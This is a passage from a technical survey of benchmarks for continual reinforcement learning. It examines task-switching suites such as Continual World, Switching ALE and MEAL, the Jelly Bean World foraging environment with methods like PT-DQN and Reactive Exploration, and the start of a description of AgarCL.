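Several of these faults come from how researchers use the environments. Experimenters can often remove time limits, and they don't have to freeze an agent after training to test it. For Atari, Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the agent's average score over its most recent training games instead, partly because they wanted agents to improve continually. An agent then has to perform well while it learns, even though the games are the same.

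Restarts are easier to remove from some environments than from others. Wan and colleagues removed them from MuJoCo with only small changes. For Atari, they removed only the time limits. In six games, the agent lost a point each time it lost a life, and the game still restarted when no lives were left. They didn't make Atari versions without restarts because doing so is, in their words, "not trivial".

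Atari games have endings built into their rules. When the last ball in Breakout is gone, the original program can only start a new game. JAXtari makes it easier to add a way to continue, because its rules for ending a game are ordinary code. An experimenter could, for example, give the player another ball and leave the wall as it was. But the experimenter would also have to decide what happens when all the bricks are gone, and the result would be a different game that only looks like Breakout.

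The best argument for Atari is that professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so, as Castro points out, they didn't shape them to suit a particular learning algorithm. Researchers who build their own worlds may do this without noticing. The games are also varied and familiar, which makes surprising results easier to spot. However, the more an experimenter rewrites a game to make it endless and changeable, the weaker this protection against bias becomes.

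Castro also argues that a benchmark remains useful even when agents already score highly on it, because researchers can still use it to find out why an algorithm works, how sensitive it is to its settings and whether a result holds from game to game. This is a good defence of Atari as a test of learning from images, exploration or learning from little experience, and the robot tasks are similarly useful for studying movement. But it doesn't show that Atari or the robot tasks can test whether an agent should keep learning, because an agent can stop learning and still score highly on them.

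Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Cell Must Go On* that most test platforms for continual reinforcement learning are familiar benchmarks with changes added. They object that the changes are usually sudden and unrelated to what the agent does, and that the underlying tasks still run in episodes.

| Family | Main obstacles | Can experimenters repair them? |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Every game ends, the rules are fixed and little stays hidden for long | The rules, yes. Removing the endings means redesigning the games |
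| Simulated robots | Time limits, fixed physics and full information | Mostly. They can remove time limits, vary the physics and hide sensor readings, but some robots also need a way to get up |
| DeepMind Lab and Minecraft | Time limits, fixed rewards and high cost | Partly. They can add tasks in Minecraft, but a single long life remains expensive |
| NetHack, Crafter and Craftax | Slow to learn from a single stream, with many difficulties mixed together | Partly. Parallel copies speed up training but don't speed up one life |
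| Go, StarCraft and Dota | Every match ends, and experiments are very expensive | Partly. Opponents that learn can carry consequences from one match to the next |

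## Is it enough to switch between familiar tasks?

The most common fix is task switching, in which the agent trains on ordinary episodic tasks one after another while keeping its network. Experimenters don't need to build a new world, and they know exactly when each change happened and what it was.

### How a run works

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) set a pattern that several later suites follow. In its main sequence, a simulated robot arm goes through ten tasks, such as using a hammer, closing a tap and unplugging a peg, in a fixed order and then repeats them, with a million steps per task. The researchers measured how much practice on each task helped with each of the others, then chose an order that mixed helpful and unhelpful neighbours.

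The agent gets a lot of help at each switch. The experimenters tell it that a new task has begun, give its network a new output layer, or "head", for that task, and empty its store of past experience. The agent needs some kind of label here because it observes only the positions of its gripper and the nearby objects, and the same positions could belong to different tasks.

At regular intervals, the experimenters test the current policy on every task in the sequence. Let pᵢ(t) be the success rate on task i at step t, N the number of tasks and T the last step of the run. Continual World uses three measures:

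average performance = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(T)

forgetting = (1/N) Σ [pᵢ(end of training on task i) − pᵢ(T)]

forward transfer = (1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (1 − Bᵢ)

Aᵢ is the agent's average success rate on task i while it trains on that task, and Bᵢ is the same average for a new agent that trains only on task i. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks sped up learning, as a share of the new agent's room for improvement.

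Suppose an arm learns to close a tap, then to push a button, then to open a drawer. Its success rates in the tests are:

| After training on | Tap | Button | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Button | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Drawer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The average performance is the mean of the last row, (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.53. The arm has lost 0.6 on the tap, 0.2 on the button and nothing yet on the drawer, so forgetting is 0.8 / 3 = 0.27.

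Forward transfer needs the averages during training:

| | Tap | Button | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| This arm (A) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| New arm (B) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| (A − B) / (1 − B) | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The mean is 0.03. It hides the fact that earlier practice helped with the button and got in the way with the drawer.

Suites define forgetting and forward transfer differently, so the same run can get different scores. The survey by Pan and colleagues leaves the last task out of forgetting, because no task comes after it, and the first task out of forward transfer, because no task comes before it. With those definitions, the arm would score 0.40 for forgetting and 0.05 for forward transfer. Some papers also use "transfer" for a different quantity, performance on a task before any training on it.

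### What the first suites found

In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways of protecting old skills with fine-tuning, which continues training without any protection. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. PackNet gives each task a share of the network's weights and then freezes them. Perfect Memory keeps all past experience and continues training on it.

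| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Measuring forgetting alone isn't enough to judge a method. Perfect Memory forgot little because it had learned little, and EWC kept its skills but learned new tasks more slowly than a new agent would. The best forward transfer was 0.20, far below the 0.46 that Wołczyk and colleagues estimated an agent could reach by starting each task from the most helpful earlier one.

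Forward transfer fell on the second pass through the ten tasks, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet, even though the agents had already trained on every task. Loss of plasticity is one possible reason. The protocol may be another, since SAC usually begins each task with an empty replay buffer and random actions. In separate tests where an agent repeated a task it had just learned, keeping the buffer or exploring with the current policy improved transfer.

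*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) draws its task sequences from four sources: six Atari games, six games with computer-generated levels, 15 tasks based on NetHack, and household chores in a realistic simulator. The strongest method, CLEAR, mixes stored and new experience. On Atari it scored 1.1 for forgetting, against 5.6 for a learner without protection against forgetting. (CORA multiplies its forgetting scores by ten, so they aren't comparable with Continual World's.) On the NetHack sequence, CLEAR did well on the first five tasks but struggled to learn later ones. Powers and colleagues interpret this as a failure to maintain plasticity, but the later tasks were also harder, so a new agent might have struggled with them too.

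Switching ALE, a sequence of Atari games from Abbas and colleagues, avoids this problem by returning to the same games. They trained Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN, on a repeating cycle of five games. They compared each return to a game with Rainbow's first visit, which stood in for an agent whose memory is wiped at every switch. That is a low standard, yet Rainbow fell below it. In most games it learned more slowly on each return and eventually stopped improving.

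The network's internal signals suggested why. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, Rainbow's weights were changing only 20 percent as much as on the first, although its errors were large. For an agent that played Alien without interruption, the figure was 75 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the units in Rainbow's later layers were still active, and an inactive unit passes on no signal for learning. Abbas and colleagues replaced each unit's output with a pair:

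CReLU(x) = [max(0, x), max(0, −x)]

One of the two is active unless x is exactly zero. With this change, Rainbow matched or beat the wiped-memory standard in all five games. It still had to relearn each game on every return, so the change restored plasticity but didn't prevent forgetting.

The kind of change also mattered. When Abbas and colleagues switched only between modes of a single game, Rainbow clearly lost plasticity in Breakout. In Freeway, it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it mostly maintained its scores. Each result comes from only five runs because the experiments took more than a month.

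*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) moved task switching into the 3D game Doom. Some of its task sequences change only the game's appearance, while others change the goal, for example from hunting enemies to hiding from them. Each task lasts 200,000 steps. On the eight-task sequence with changing goals, PackNet averaged 0.82 and fine-tuning 0.44, where 1 is the level of an agent trained on a single task until it stops improving. On a harder version of the same tasks, no method scored above 0.20. PackNet's forgetting there was only 0.04, so its main difficulty was learning the tasks.

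### From ten tasks to a hundred

These suites used short sequences, partly because they were slow to run. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025; ICML 2026) point out in *MEAL* that most papers use only 3 to 10 tasks. In MEAL, two agents cook and deliver soup together, and a program generates a new kitchen for each task. A graphics processor can simulate 100 million steps in about two minutes, so a run of 100 kitchens takes a few hours.

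The longer run reversed one of the conclusions. A score of 1 here means as much soup as a single agent working perfectly could deliver:

| Method | 10 kitchens | 100 kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Online EWC | 1.55 | 1.45 |

The reason lies in the penalty that EWC adds to the training objective for each earlier task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the earlier task, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the weight mattered to that task, and λ is the overall strength of the penalty. By the hundredth kitchen, 99 of these penalties hold the weights in place and the network can hardly learn. Online EWC works better over a long run because it keeps one running estimate of importance, in which older tasks gradually count for less. An experiment that stopped after ten kitchens would have shown no difference between the methods.

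In MEAL, removing the agent's separate output heads reduced the scores of three tested methods to about a third. Tomilin and colleagues found less loss of plasticity than earlier studies had, and they suspect the separate heads are why.

Other recent suites add variety more than length. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) simulates a wheeled robot and a robot arm with realistic physics and sensors, and models one set of arm tasks on Continual World. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) uses streams of four mazes, some of which repeat. Its agents learn from ten hours of recorded human play, so they never experience the results of their own actions while learning.

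### The same robot with different physics

Experimenters can also keep the task and change the body or the ground. The best-known example is Slippery Ant, named in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). In the version from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a simulated four-legged robot has to move forward quickly and efficiently, and the floor's friction changes every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. It kept most of its ability to adapt when combined with L2 regularisation, which keeps the weights small, and continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a few little-used units. The results are averages over 100 runs.

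Dohare and colleagues then held the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps but still collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. A decline in a changing world therefore doesn't prove that the changes caused it. Without this control, Slippery Ant would look like evidence that PPO fails because it can't cope with changes in friction.

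Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In tasks like this one, PPO's network outputs an average action, and the agent picks its actual action at random from a bell curve around it. The width of the curve, σ, sets how much the agent explores, and PPO tends to shrink it during training. They proved that, under certain conditions, the learning signal grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ halves, the curvature quadruples, and a step size that used to be safe may become too large.

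They reran Slippery Ant 100 times and found that σ collapsed along with the reward in standard PPO but stayed higher with the successful remedies. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed at a little over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. In another test, they left PPO's network unprotected and made σ follow the path it had taken under L2 regularisation with a retuned optimiser. PPO did about as well as the regularised version. When they ran the final policies without random variation, continual backpropagation scored about 20 percent lower than either of these two versions of PPO, although Dohare and colleagues had found it better overall.

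Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain why these remedies work. Their matched test is good evidence for this in Slippery Ant, where much of what looked like an inability to learn may have been a failure to try anything new. But σ can't explain the results in Switching ALE, because Rainbow chooses from a list of joystick moves and has no σ.

The newest suites add damage and safety limits. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) remove a leg from HalfCheetah, or two legs from Ant, and later restore them. The robot's condition changes every million steps, and each kind of damage returns once. The robot should run fast but stay below a speed limit. In a third benchmark, based on Continual World, an arm has to work around a mug of coffee without tipping it.

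The table shows the results for HalfCheetah over five runs. CPO is a standard method for learning under safety limits. Safe EWC is EWC with five times the safety cost subtracted from the reward. Forgetting here is the drop between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next, as a share of what the agent had gained.

| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
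| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

EWC alone didn't reduce forgetting here, and CPO kept the robot slow but led to more forgetting. Safe EWC succeeded only 14 percent of the time on the coffee task, compared with 89 percent for PPO, though it otherwise looked like a good compromise. Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to prevent forgetting of old conditions and maintain safety at the same time.

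### What does a switch leave out?

Task switching is useful for diagnosing an agent's failures. When an old task returns, researchers can use the learning curve to tell forgetting from lost plasticity, though poor exploration can look like lost plasticity. Because they know when the task changed, they can also tell whether a drop in reward came from the world or the agent. But most task-switching suites simplify the agent's problem in ways that matter for lifelong learning.

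These suites still reset the agent. In Slippery Ant, each episode begins in a standard state and lasts at most 1,000 steps. The friction changes only between episodes, so the ant never has to adjust to a new surface mid-stride. If it falls, it starts the next episode back on its feet. A method could score well on every suite described here and still get permanently stuck once nobody resets it.

The timing of the changes also doesn't depend on what the agent does. The floor gets slippery at step 2 million however the ant has been walking, so the ant can't learn to prevent it. In one variant of MEAL, the agent cooks with eight different partners in turn, but each partner is frozen and never adapts to the agent's habits.

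Abrupt, announced changes favour methods that depend on a signal that a task has ended. EWC uses that signal to record which weights mattered, and PackNet uses it to divide up its network. PackNet also needs the task's identity during testing. If friction drifted a little every day, there would be no obvious point at which to carry out these steps. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that Continual World can't test methods for gradual drift. According to Pan and colleagues, some researchers use "continual reinforcement learning" only for problems where the agent can't see the boundaries between tasks, and call the rest "semi-continual".

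Every sequence also ends, and PackNet uses the number of tasks to set each task's share of the network. With 20 tasks, an equal share is 5 percent, but an agent whose tasks never end can't calculate a share. It eventually has to give up something old to make room. Wołczyk and colleagues call this "graceful forgetting" and say that studying it will require much longer sequences, perhaps unlimited ones.

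The usual final score is also a problem because it measures average performance by testing the policy as it stands at step T. An agent that stopped learning at step T would get exactly the same score. With PackNet, that frozen agent is a set of finished solutions and a label that selects which one to use. Such an agent is useful, but a test of lifelong learning should distinguish it from one that keeps learning. Forward transfer and the learning curves on later visits do reward continued learning, so they are the more relevant results here.

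A more practical complaint is that researchers keep inventing variants that few others use again. Coursey and colleagues made a new sequence of three arm tasks because most of Continual World's ten were too hard for PPO-style methods in the time allowed. They built on Meta-World, the set of tasks underlying Continual World, because nobody was actively maintaining Continual World itself. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) used a later version of the same ten tasks because the original had errors in the rewards, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Some suites are reused, though. Many researchers have used Continual World, and Slippery Ant has become a common test of plasticity in PPO. Grieco and colleagues could check the earlier explanation because the code was public and the setup was simple enough to repeat exactly.

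### In defence of the switch

Sudden change is often realistic. A robot can lose a leg or a motor in an instant, and a warehouse can replace its conveyor belts over a weekend. Grieco and colleagues tested a sudden change on a real robot arm. They trained policies in simulation, locked the arm's first joint, continued the training, and then ran them on the real arm. When they reset σ to its starting value before the extra training, the policies reached 50 target positions more accurately than when they left σ shrunken.

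Coursey and colleagues give two reasons for using large, announced changes. They consider such changes more challenging than gradual ones, and they note that an agent that had to detect each change might fail because of poor detection, which would make the test a poor measure of its ability to learn or remember. The first reason is weaker, because a slow drift can be harder if the agent doesn't notice it until its old habits have stopped working. But it is sensible to separate detection from learning, as long as someone later tests the two together.

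The best argument for task switching is that it lets researchers isolate causes. Dohare and colleagues learned that PPO collapses even when the environment doesn't change because they could hold friction constant. Grieco and colleagues could then replace one quantity, σ, and keep everything else the same. Neither experiment would have been possible in a rich world where everything changes at once.

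Switching between familiar tasks is enough to diagnose forgetting and loss of plasticity, and a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed in a harder world. But it doesn't show that an agent can look after itself over a long life, because restarts remove some of the need to. Experimenters don't need restarts to time a change precisely, since they can switch the rewards at a known time inside a single world that never resets.

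## What happened in Jelly Bean World, the first test world built for never-ending learning?

Platanios and colleagues developed Jelly Bean World, a single test world for never-ending learning, after a 2018 graduate class on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. In this world, an agent walks over an endless grid and collects items, some good and some bad.

### A map that grows as the agent walks

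A computer can't store an endless map, so the program creates it in square patches as the agent comes near. In the main case studies, each patch measures 64 by 64 squares. Two functions control where items appear. The intensity f sets how common a kind of item is, and the interaction g sets how one item affects the chance of finding another nearby. The probability of a whole arrangement of items I₁, I₂, … is proportional to

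exp( Σ f(Iᵢ) + Σ g(Iᵢ, Iⱼ) )

In one configuration, onions have an intensity of −5, so adding one onion to an arrangement makes it about 150 times less likely (e⁵ ≈ 148), other things being equal. A jelly bean and a banana within about three squares of each other have an interaction of 2, which multiplies the arrangement's probability by e² ≈ 7.4, so the two tend to appear together. Other intensity and interaction functions produce straight walls, irregular forests and rare truffles among the trees.

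To fill a new patch, the program copies the items from an existing patch and then tries 10,000 random changes, each adding or removing one item. It keeps the changes that make the arrangement more probable and some that make it less probable, a standard technique called Metropolis-Hastings sampling. It also provisionally fills the missing neighbouring patches so that the new patch has no artificial edge, and it may redraw those neighbours when the agent reaches them.

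In the case studies, the agent can only move forward, turn left or turn right. An item disappears when the agent collects it. Experimenters can also add rules that link items, such as requiring an axe to collect wood.

### Sight and smell

The agent has two senses. In the main case studies it sees the colour of every square up to eight squares away, unless the experimenters narrow its field of view or let walls and trees block the view. It smells only the square it stands on, but scent spreads from square to square. The scent S at position (x, y) and time t is

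S(x, y, t) = C(x, y, t) + λS(x, y, t−1) + αN(x, y, t−1)

C is the fresh scent from whatever is on the square now. The second term is the share λ of the square's scent that remains from the previous step. The last term is the scent that drifts in from the four neighbouring squares, where N is their combined scent and α is the share each passes on. Scent has three components, much as colour has red, green and blue, and each kind of item has its own mixture.

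The case studies use λ = 0.4 and α = 0.14. At each step, 40 percent of a square's scent stays, 14 percent moves to each of its four neighbours, and the remaining 4 percent vanishes. After the agent collects an item, the total scent left from that item halves about every 17 steps.

Platanios and colleagues intended sight and scent to complement each other. Sight is precise but short-ranged, while scent carries further but mixes the traces of many items. An agent also needs memory to follow a scent, because it can find the direction only by comparing the scent on one square with the scent on the next.

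### Rewards on a timetable

The experimenter defines the task with a reward function, such as +1 for each jelly bean and −1 for each onion. A schedule sets which reward function applies at each step. A fixed schedule always uses the same reward function. A staged one, which Platanios and colleagues call a curriculum, goes through a list of reward functions and stays on the last. A cyclical one repeats the list forever.

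The agents in the case studies learned with PPO. Their network included an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. Each result is an average over 20 runs, and the reward rate uses a 100,000-step window.

### Stuck with a fixed reward

In the first case study, agents earned a point for each jelly bean and lost one for each onion, and these rewards never changed. The agents improved for about the first million of 10 million steps. Then their reward rate fell, and eventually they got stuck and collected nothing. Platanios and colleagues found the same problem with other networks and with DQN. They saw some agents stay in an area they had already emptied of jelly beans and others keep turning on the spot.

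This failure concerns exploration. Because the reward was fixed, it doesn't show that the agents couldn't cope with changing rules. Eaten jelly beans don't come back, so each one an agent eats leaves fewer nearby. On bare ground every action earns 0, so the agent gets no sign that walking on is better than turning. Random wandering is a slow way out, since a walker on an open grid that picks a random direction for each step needs about 2,500 steps on average to get 50 squares away.

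The agents could still recover from their mistakes. An empty area stays empty, but the map has no end, so unless walls enclose an agent, it can walk to untouched ground and lose only the time the walk takes.

Even an agent that doesn't learn can get trapped. Platanios and colleagues wrote a greedy program that takes the shortest visible path to the nearest jelly bean and never steps on an onion. It eventually ends up between two clusters of onions, one shaped like a cup and the other like an upside-down cup. It walks into one cup, turns around, walks into the other, and repeats this forever. Loss of plasticity can't explain this, because the program has no neural network.

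A later experiment shows that the first result depends on the details of the setup. Tang and colleagues trained DQN for 10 million steps in a simpler version of Jelly Bean World with the same fixed rewards. Over 30 runs, it learned to forage about as well as a greedy search program and showed no later decline. They spread the items evenly, with a probability of 0.1, so an untouched view of 11 by 11 squares held a dozen or more. Their agent also moved directly up, down, left or right, so it couldn't waste steps turning. They didn't test which difference mattered, but their result shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn endless foraging in at least one version of this world.

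### When good and bad trade places

The second case study added change by swapping the rewards for jelly beans and onions every 100,000 steps. After every swap, the agents learned the task more or less from scratch, and eventually they couldn't learn either task.

The early relearning is better evidence about the effects of change than the final collapse, because agents with a fixed reward also eventually stopped collecting anything. As with PPO in Slippery Ant, the collapse may have a cause unrelated to the changes. The curve also doesn't show how fast the agents adjusted within a phase. Its averaging window is as long as a phase, so most points combine results from before and after a swap.

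The task resembles the berry world, where a frozen agent with a memory did very well by switching colour after one bad berry. But the network that Platanios and colleagues describe receives sight and scent, not the reward. Jelly beans look and smell the same in both phases, so the LSTM had no practical way to detect a swap, and the agent could adapt only by changing its weights. The experiment therefore tests continued learning in that agent, though an agent that received its latest reward as an input might not need to keep learning.

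Platanios and colleagues also tried introducing rewards in stages. The full task was to collect jelly beans and avoid onions. Agents that started with only collecting learned the full task faster than agents that started with only avoiding or with both, but all of them reached a similar level in the end. Starting with avoidance probably teaches little because an agent can avoid onions perfectly by standing still.

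### Why did a second sense make things worse?

In the third case study, agents had to collect onions in a world with walls. Agents that could only see earned more reward than agents that could only smell. Oddly, the vision-only agents also earned more than agents with both senses, even though those agents could have ignored smell.

Platanios and colleagues see this as a weakness of the network, and suggest that walls are part of the reason. Scent passes through walls but agents don't, so following a growing smell can lead to a dead end. They then built a second world without walls, where agents collected jelly beans and vision reached only five squares ahead, within a 60-degree angle. In this world, agents that could only smell did better than agents that could only see and agents that had both senses.

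The diffusion equation suggests another reason. With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.14, an item nine squares away, just out of sight in the first world, contributes less than 1 percent of the scent it produces on its own square. Scent from nearby items easily masks this, so the agents could learn little from scent that they couldn't already see. In the second world, they could use it to detect items behind and beside them. Neither explanation accounts for why some agents did worse with both senses than with the better one alone. Their networks evidently had trouble learning which input to rely on.

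### PT-DQN: a slow estimate and a fast correction

The relearning problem attracted the most follow-up work. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, proposed splitting an agent's value estimates into two parts. The permanent part P learns slowly and holds what tends to be true over the agent's whole life. The transient part T learns quickly, corrects P for current conditions and then fades. The agent acts on their sum:

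Q(s, a) = P(s, a) + T(s, a)

This is the estimated future reward of taking action a in state s. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table of values and learns in three steps.

1. After every action, the agent calculates the error of the combined estimate, δ = R + γ max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. It adds a fraction of δ to T and leaves P alone.
2. Every k steps, it moves P a small part of the way towards Q for the states and actions it has recently met. Since Q − P = T, this means that P absorbs a little of the correction.
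3. It then multiplies T by a number between 0 and 1, so that the old correction fades.

PT-DQN does the same with two neural networks. The agent doesn't need to know when the world changes, because steps 2 and 3 run on a schedule.

Suppose an item's reward alternates between 2 and −1, and the agent has to learn only what the item is worth right now. Anand and Precup prove that, under certain conditions, the permanent part settles on the average over all tasks, which here is 0.5. Suppose also that each taste of the item removes a tenth of the error, and that T happens to be zero when the reward changes. The table shows how many tastes the agent needs before its estimate has the right sign:

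| | From 2 to −1 | From −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary estimate | 11 | 4 |
| Permanent and transient parts | 4 | 0 |

The second column matters more than it appears to. An agent that values the item at −1 avoids it, so it discovers that the item has become good only after eating it by accident four times. An agent whose estimate has returned to 0.5 tries the item straight away, but it has this advantage only if the old correction has faded. If T still holds its full value at the switch, the agent starts just as far from the truth as an ordinary learner.

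Anand and Precup tested PT-DQN in Jelly Bean World for 2.1 million steps, over 30 runs. The agent saw an 11-by-11-square area with three kinds of item, and the rewards changed every 150,000 steps. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that some items in this set-up are always worth 0.1 and others alternate between −1 and 2.

PT-DQN earned clearly more reward than ordinary DQN, whose performance declined over the run. It also beat two rivals that looked stronger. The first was DQN with a large store of past experience, which Anand and Precup think did badly because the store filled with outdated rewards. The second had a separate output head for each task and was told which task was current. The researchers suggest its heads became outdated because the layers they shared kept changing, and say a larger or pretrained network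 might have done better. PT-DQN's two networks were each half the usual size, so extra capacity doesn't explain its lead.

Meinert and colleagues note that the experiment measures adaptation to unannounced reversals but doesn't separately measure whether the agent keeps its earlier abilities. The agents used a discount factor of 0.9, at which a reward 20 steps away counts for 12 percent of its value. They therefore had little reason to plan a long walk to richer ground, which the agents in the first case study failed to do.

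PT-DQN's advantage hasn't carried over to every setting. Tang and colleagues found no significant gain over DQN in Forager, their test world. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Anand and Precup (2026) report that the design with two neural networks failed to learn a useful policy in a task based on photographs. They replaced the transient network with a table that stores values for specific observations, and the new version adapted quickly. They tested it on photographs and Craftax, but not in Jelly Bean World.

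Mesbahi and colleagues used the world to compare several remedies. They chose each agent's settings using the first fifth of a 1.5-million-step run, then ran the agent for the full length. With these settings, DQN started well but did worse over its lifetime than with the default ones. PT-DQN and keeping the weights small both helped, but keeping the weights near their starting values helped most. CReLU, which had worked in Switching ALE, did well at first but collapsed after the third swap, though here they applied it only to the last layer.

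### Reactive Exploration: a reward for surprise

In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) instead rewarded the agent for visiting places where its predictions failed, because an agent can adapt to a change only if it finds out what has changed.

The agent learns one model that predicts what it will observe next and another that predicts its reward. Its learning algorithm then receives a weighted sum:

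reward for learning = a · (observation error) + b · (reward error) + c · (actual reward)

The three weights add up to 1. The reward error is half the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward. If a green item has always earned 1 point and suddenly takes 1 point away, the error is ½ × (1 − (−1))² = 2, so the first few bad items bring the agent a bonus even though they lose it points. As the predictions improve, the bonus shrinks and the agent returns to collecting ordinary reward. A third model, which predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it, helps the agent ignore random events its actions can't influence.

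Steinparz and colleagues first tested PPO and DQN without the bonus, in a version of Jelly Bean World where green items were worth 1 and red items −1. Both kinds were equally common and easy to reach. During each run of 2 million steps, the rewards reversed either suddenly or gradually, over intervals of a million or 100,000 steps. PPO coped well with slow, gradual reversals and had the most trouble with sudden ones every 100,000 steps. DQN failed in all four cases. It did recover from sudden reversals every million steps when the researchers gave it a smaller store of experience and restarted its exploration after each change, but an agent in an unfamiliar world wouldn't know when to restart exploring.

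PPO did better here than in the 2020 case study, even when the rewards reversed just as often. The world was easier, and the main version of PPO had no recurrent memory. When Steinparz and colleagues added it, the agent learned much more slowly, so the LSTM in the 2020 study may have contributed to PPO's failure there.

They then changed the agent's visual input every 500,000 steps. PPO coped fairly well when they rotated the image by 90 degrees, but failed completely when they changed the colours of the items and the background. It recovered at once when the original colours returned. Steinparz and colleagues conclude that it hadn't forgotten anything, though it may have learned too little in the meantime to overwrite what it had learned before.

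With the surprise bonus, PPO adapted to the new colours as well. The bonus, based on observation error, had a weight of 0.85, and the actual reward had a weight of 0.15. The agent didn't explore enough when the bonus had too little weight, and did nothing but explore when it had too much. The improvement is large, but it is based on five runs. The tiny reported p-values overstate the certainty because they come from comparing many moments within those runs, which are not independent of one another.

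A bonus for surprise might also help the agents that got stuck when nothing changed, because an emptied area soon becomes more predictable than unexplored ground. Steinparz and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiments, like those on PT-DQN, only covered settings where rewards or observations changed.

### Why did so few researchers use it?

Tang and colleagues know of only two papers that have used Jelly Bean World, the 2023 paper on PT-DQN and the one by Mesbahi and colleagues. Reactive Exploration also used it, which brings the total to at least three. Steinparz and colleagues describe the world as "commonly used" for evaluating lifelong learners, but three papers in six years are weak evidence for that. Meinert and colleagues have nonetheless based a proposed benchmark on it, and people can also play the benchmark as a game.

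Tang and colleagues suggest that researchers stayed away because the program is fairly slow and uses more and more memory. Memory use grows because the map is endless and the program has to keep every patch the agent has visited, including which items are gone, in case the agent returns. An agent that walks in a straight line enters a new 64-square patch every 64 steps, and in a test with such an agent, memory use rose steadily to 13.2 gigabytes over 10 million steps. Memory use grows faster the better an agent explores, and hardly grows at all if the agent only turns on the spot.

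This explanation is plausible for long experiments but less so for short ones. Anand and Precup chose Jelly Bean World partly because it needed relatively little computing, and they were able to do 30 runs and search widely for good settings. But their runs lasted only 2.1 million steps, and those of Steinparz and Mesbahi were slightly shorter. The runs in all three papers ended after about a fifth of the 10 million steps over which the first agents had got stuck.

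## What have the newer worlds, AgarCL and Forager, shown?

Jelly Bean World was too slow and used too much memory for very long experiments. It was also simple, with little changing apart from the rewards. Fixing one problem tends to make the other worse, because a richer world takes more computing. AgarCL and Forager, which both appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, are at opposite ends of this tradeoff. AgarCL is a crowded arena with moving rivals, where a single run can take a week. Forager is a plain grid of mushrooms that runs more than a hundred times as fast.

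### A cell that slows down as it grows

Mohamed and colleagues based AgarCL on Agar.io, an online game in which players control circular cells and try to eat one another. They kept even its obscure rules because nobody designed the game for AI research, and they didn't want their own expectations to shape the test. Castro defends Atari games for the same reason.

The agent starts as a single cell with a mass of 25. It grows by eating pellets, each worth one unit of mass, and by swallowing smaller cells, whose entire mass it gains. Its rivals are bots that follow fixed rules. All collect pellets, but some also hunt smaller cells and some flee larger ones. The arena also contains viruses, which break up or feed any cell that touches them, depending on the cell's size.

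At each decision the agent picks a direction, and it can also split or eject mass. Splitting cuts each cell that is large enough in half and throws one half forward. This lets a slow cell catch faster prey, but the halves are easier to eat. The agent can also feed ejected mass to a virus, which after about seven feedings shoots out a new virus that may break up a large rival.

A cell's speed v depends on its mass m:

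v = 100 / m^0.439

Cells slow down as they grow, from a speed of about 24 when new to about 5 at a mass of 1,000. Each cell also loses 0.2 percent of its mass per second, which is 2 units for a cell of 1,000 and almost nothing for a new one. A cell that eats one pellet per second levels off at a mass of 500, where the loss equals the gain. If a cell stops eating, it shrinks by half in just under six minutes.

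In AgarCL, the view zooms out as the agent grows, until a very large agent can see the whole arena. Growth changes how the agent moves, what its surroundings look like and which rivals are dangerous. These changes are mostly gradual and result from the agent's own actions, unlike the scheduled switches in most other suites.

Strictly speaking, AgarCL's rules stay fixed, because the speed formula never changes and the agent's mass is part of the state. So AgarCL tests how well an agent handles a large world with lasting consequences more than how well it handles changing rules.

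When an agent in AgarCL is eaten, it comes back with a mass of 25, but nothing else in the world resets. The rival that ate it keeps the mass it gained.

### What does the reward add up to?

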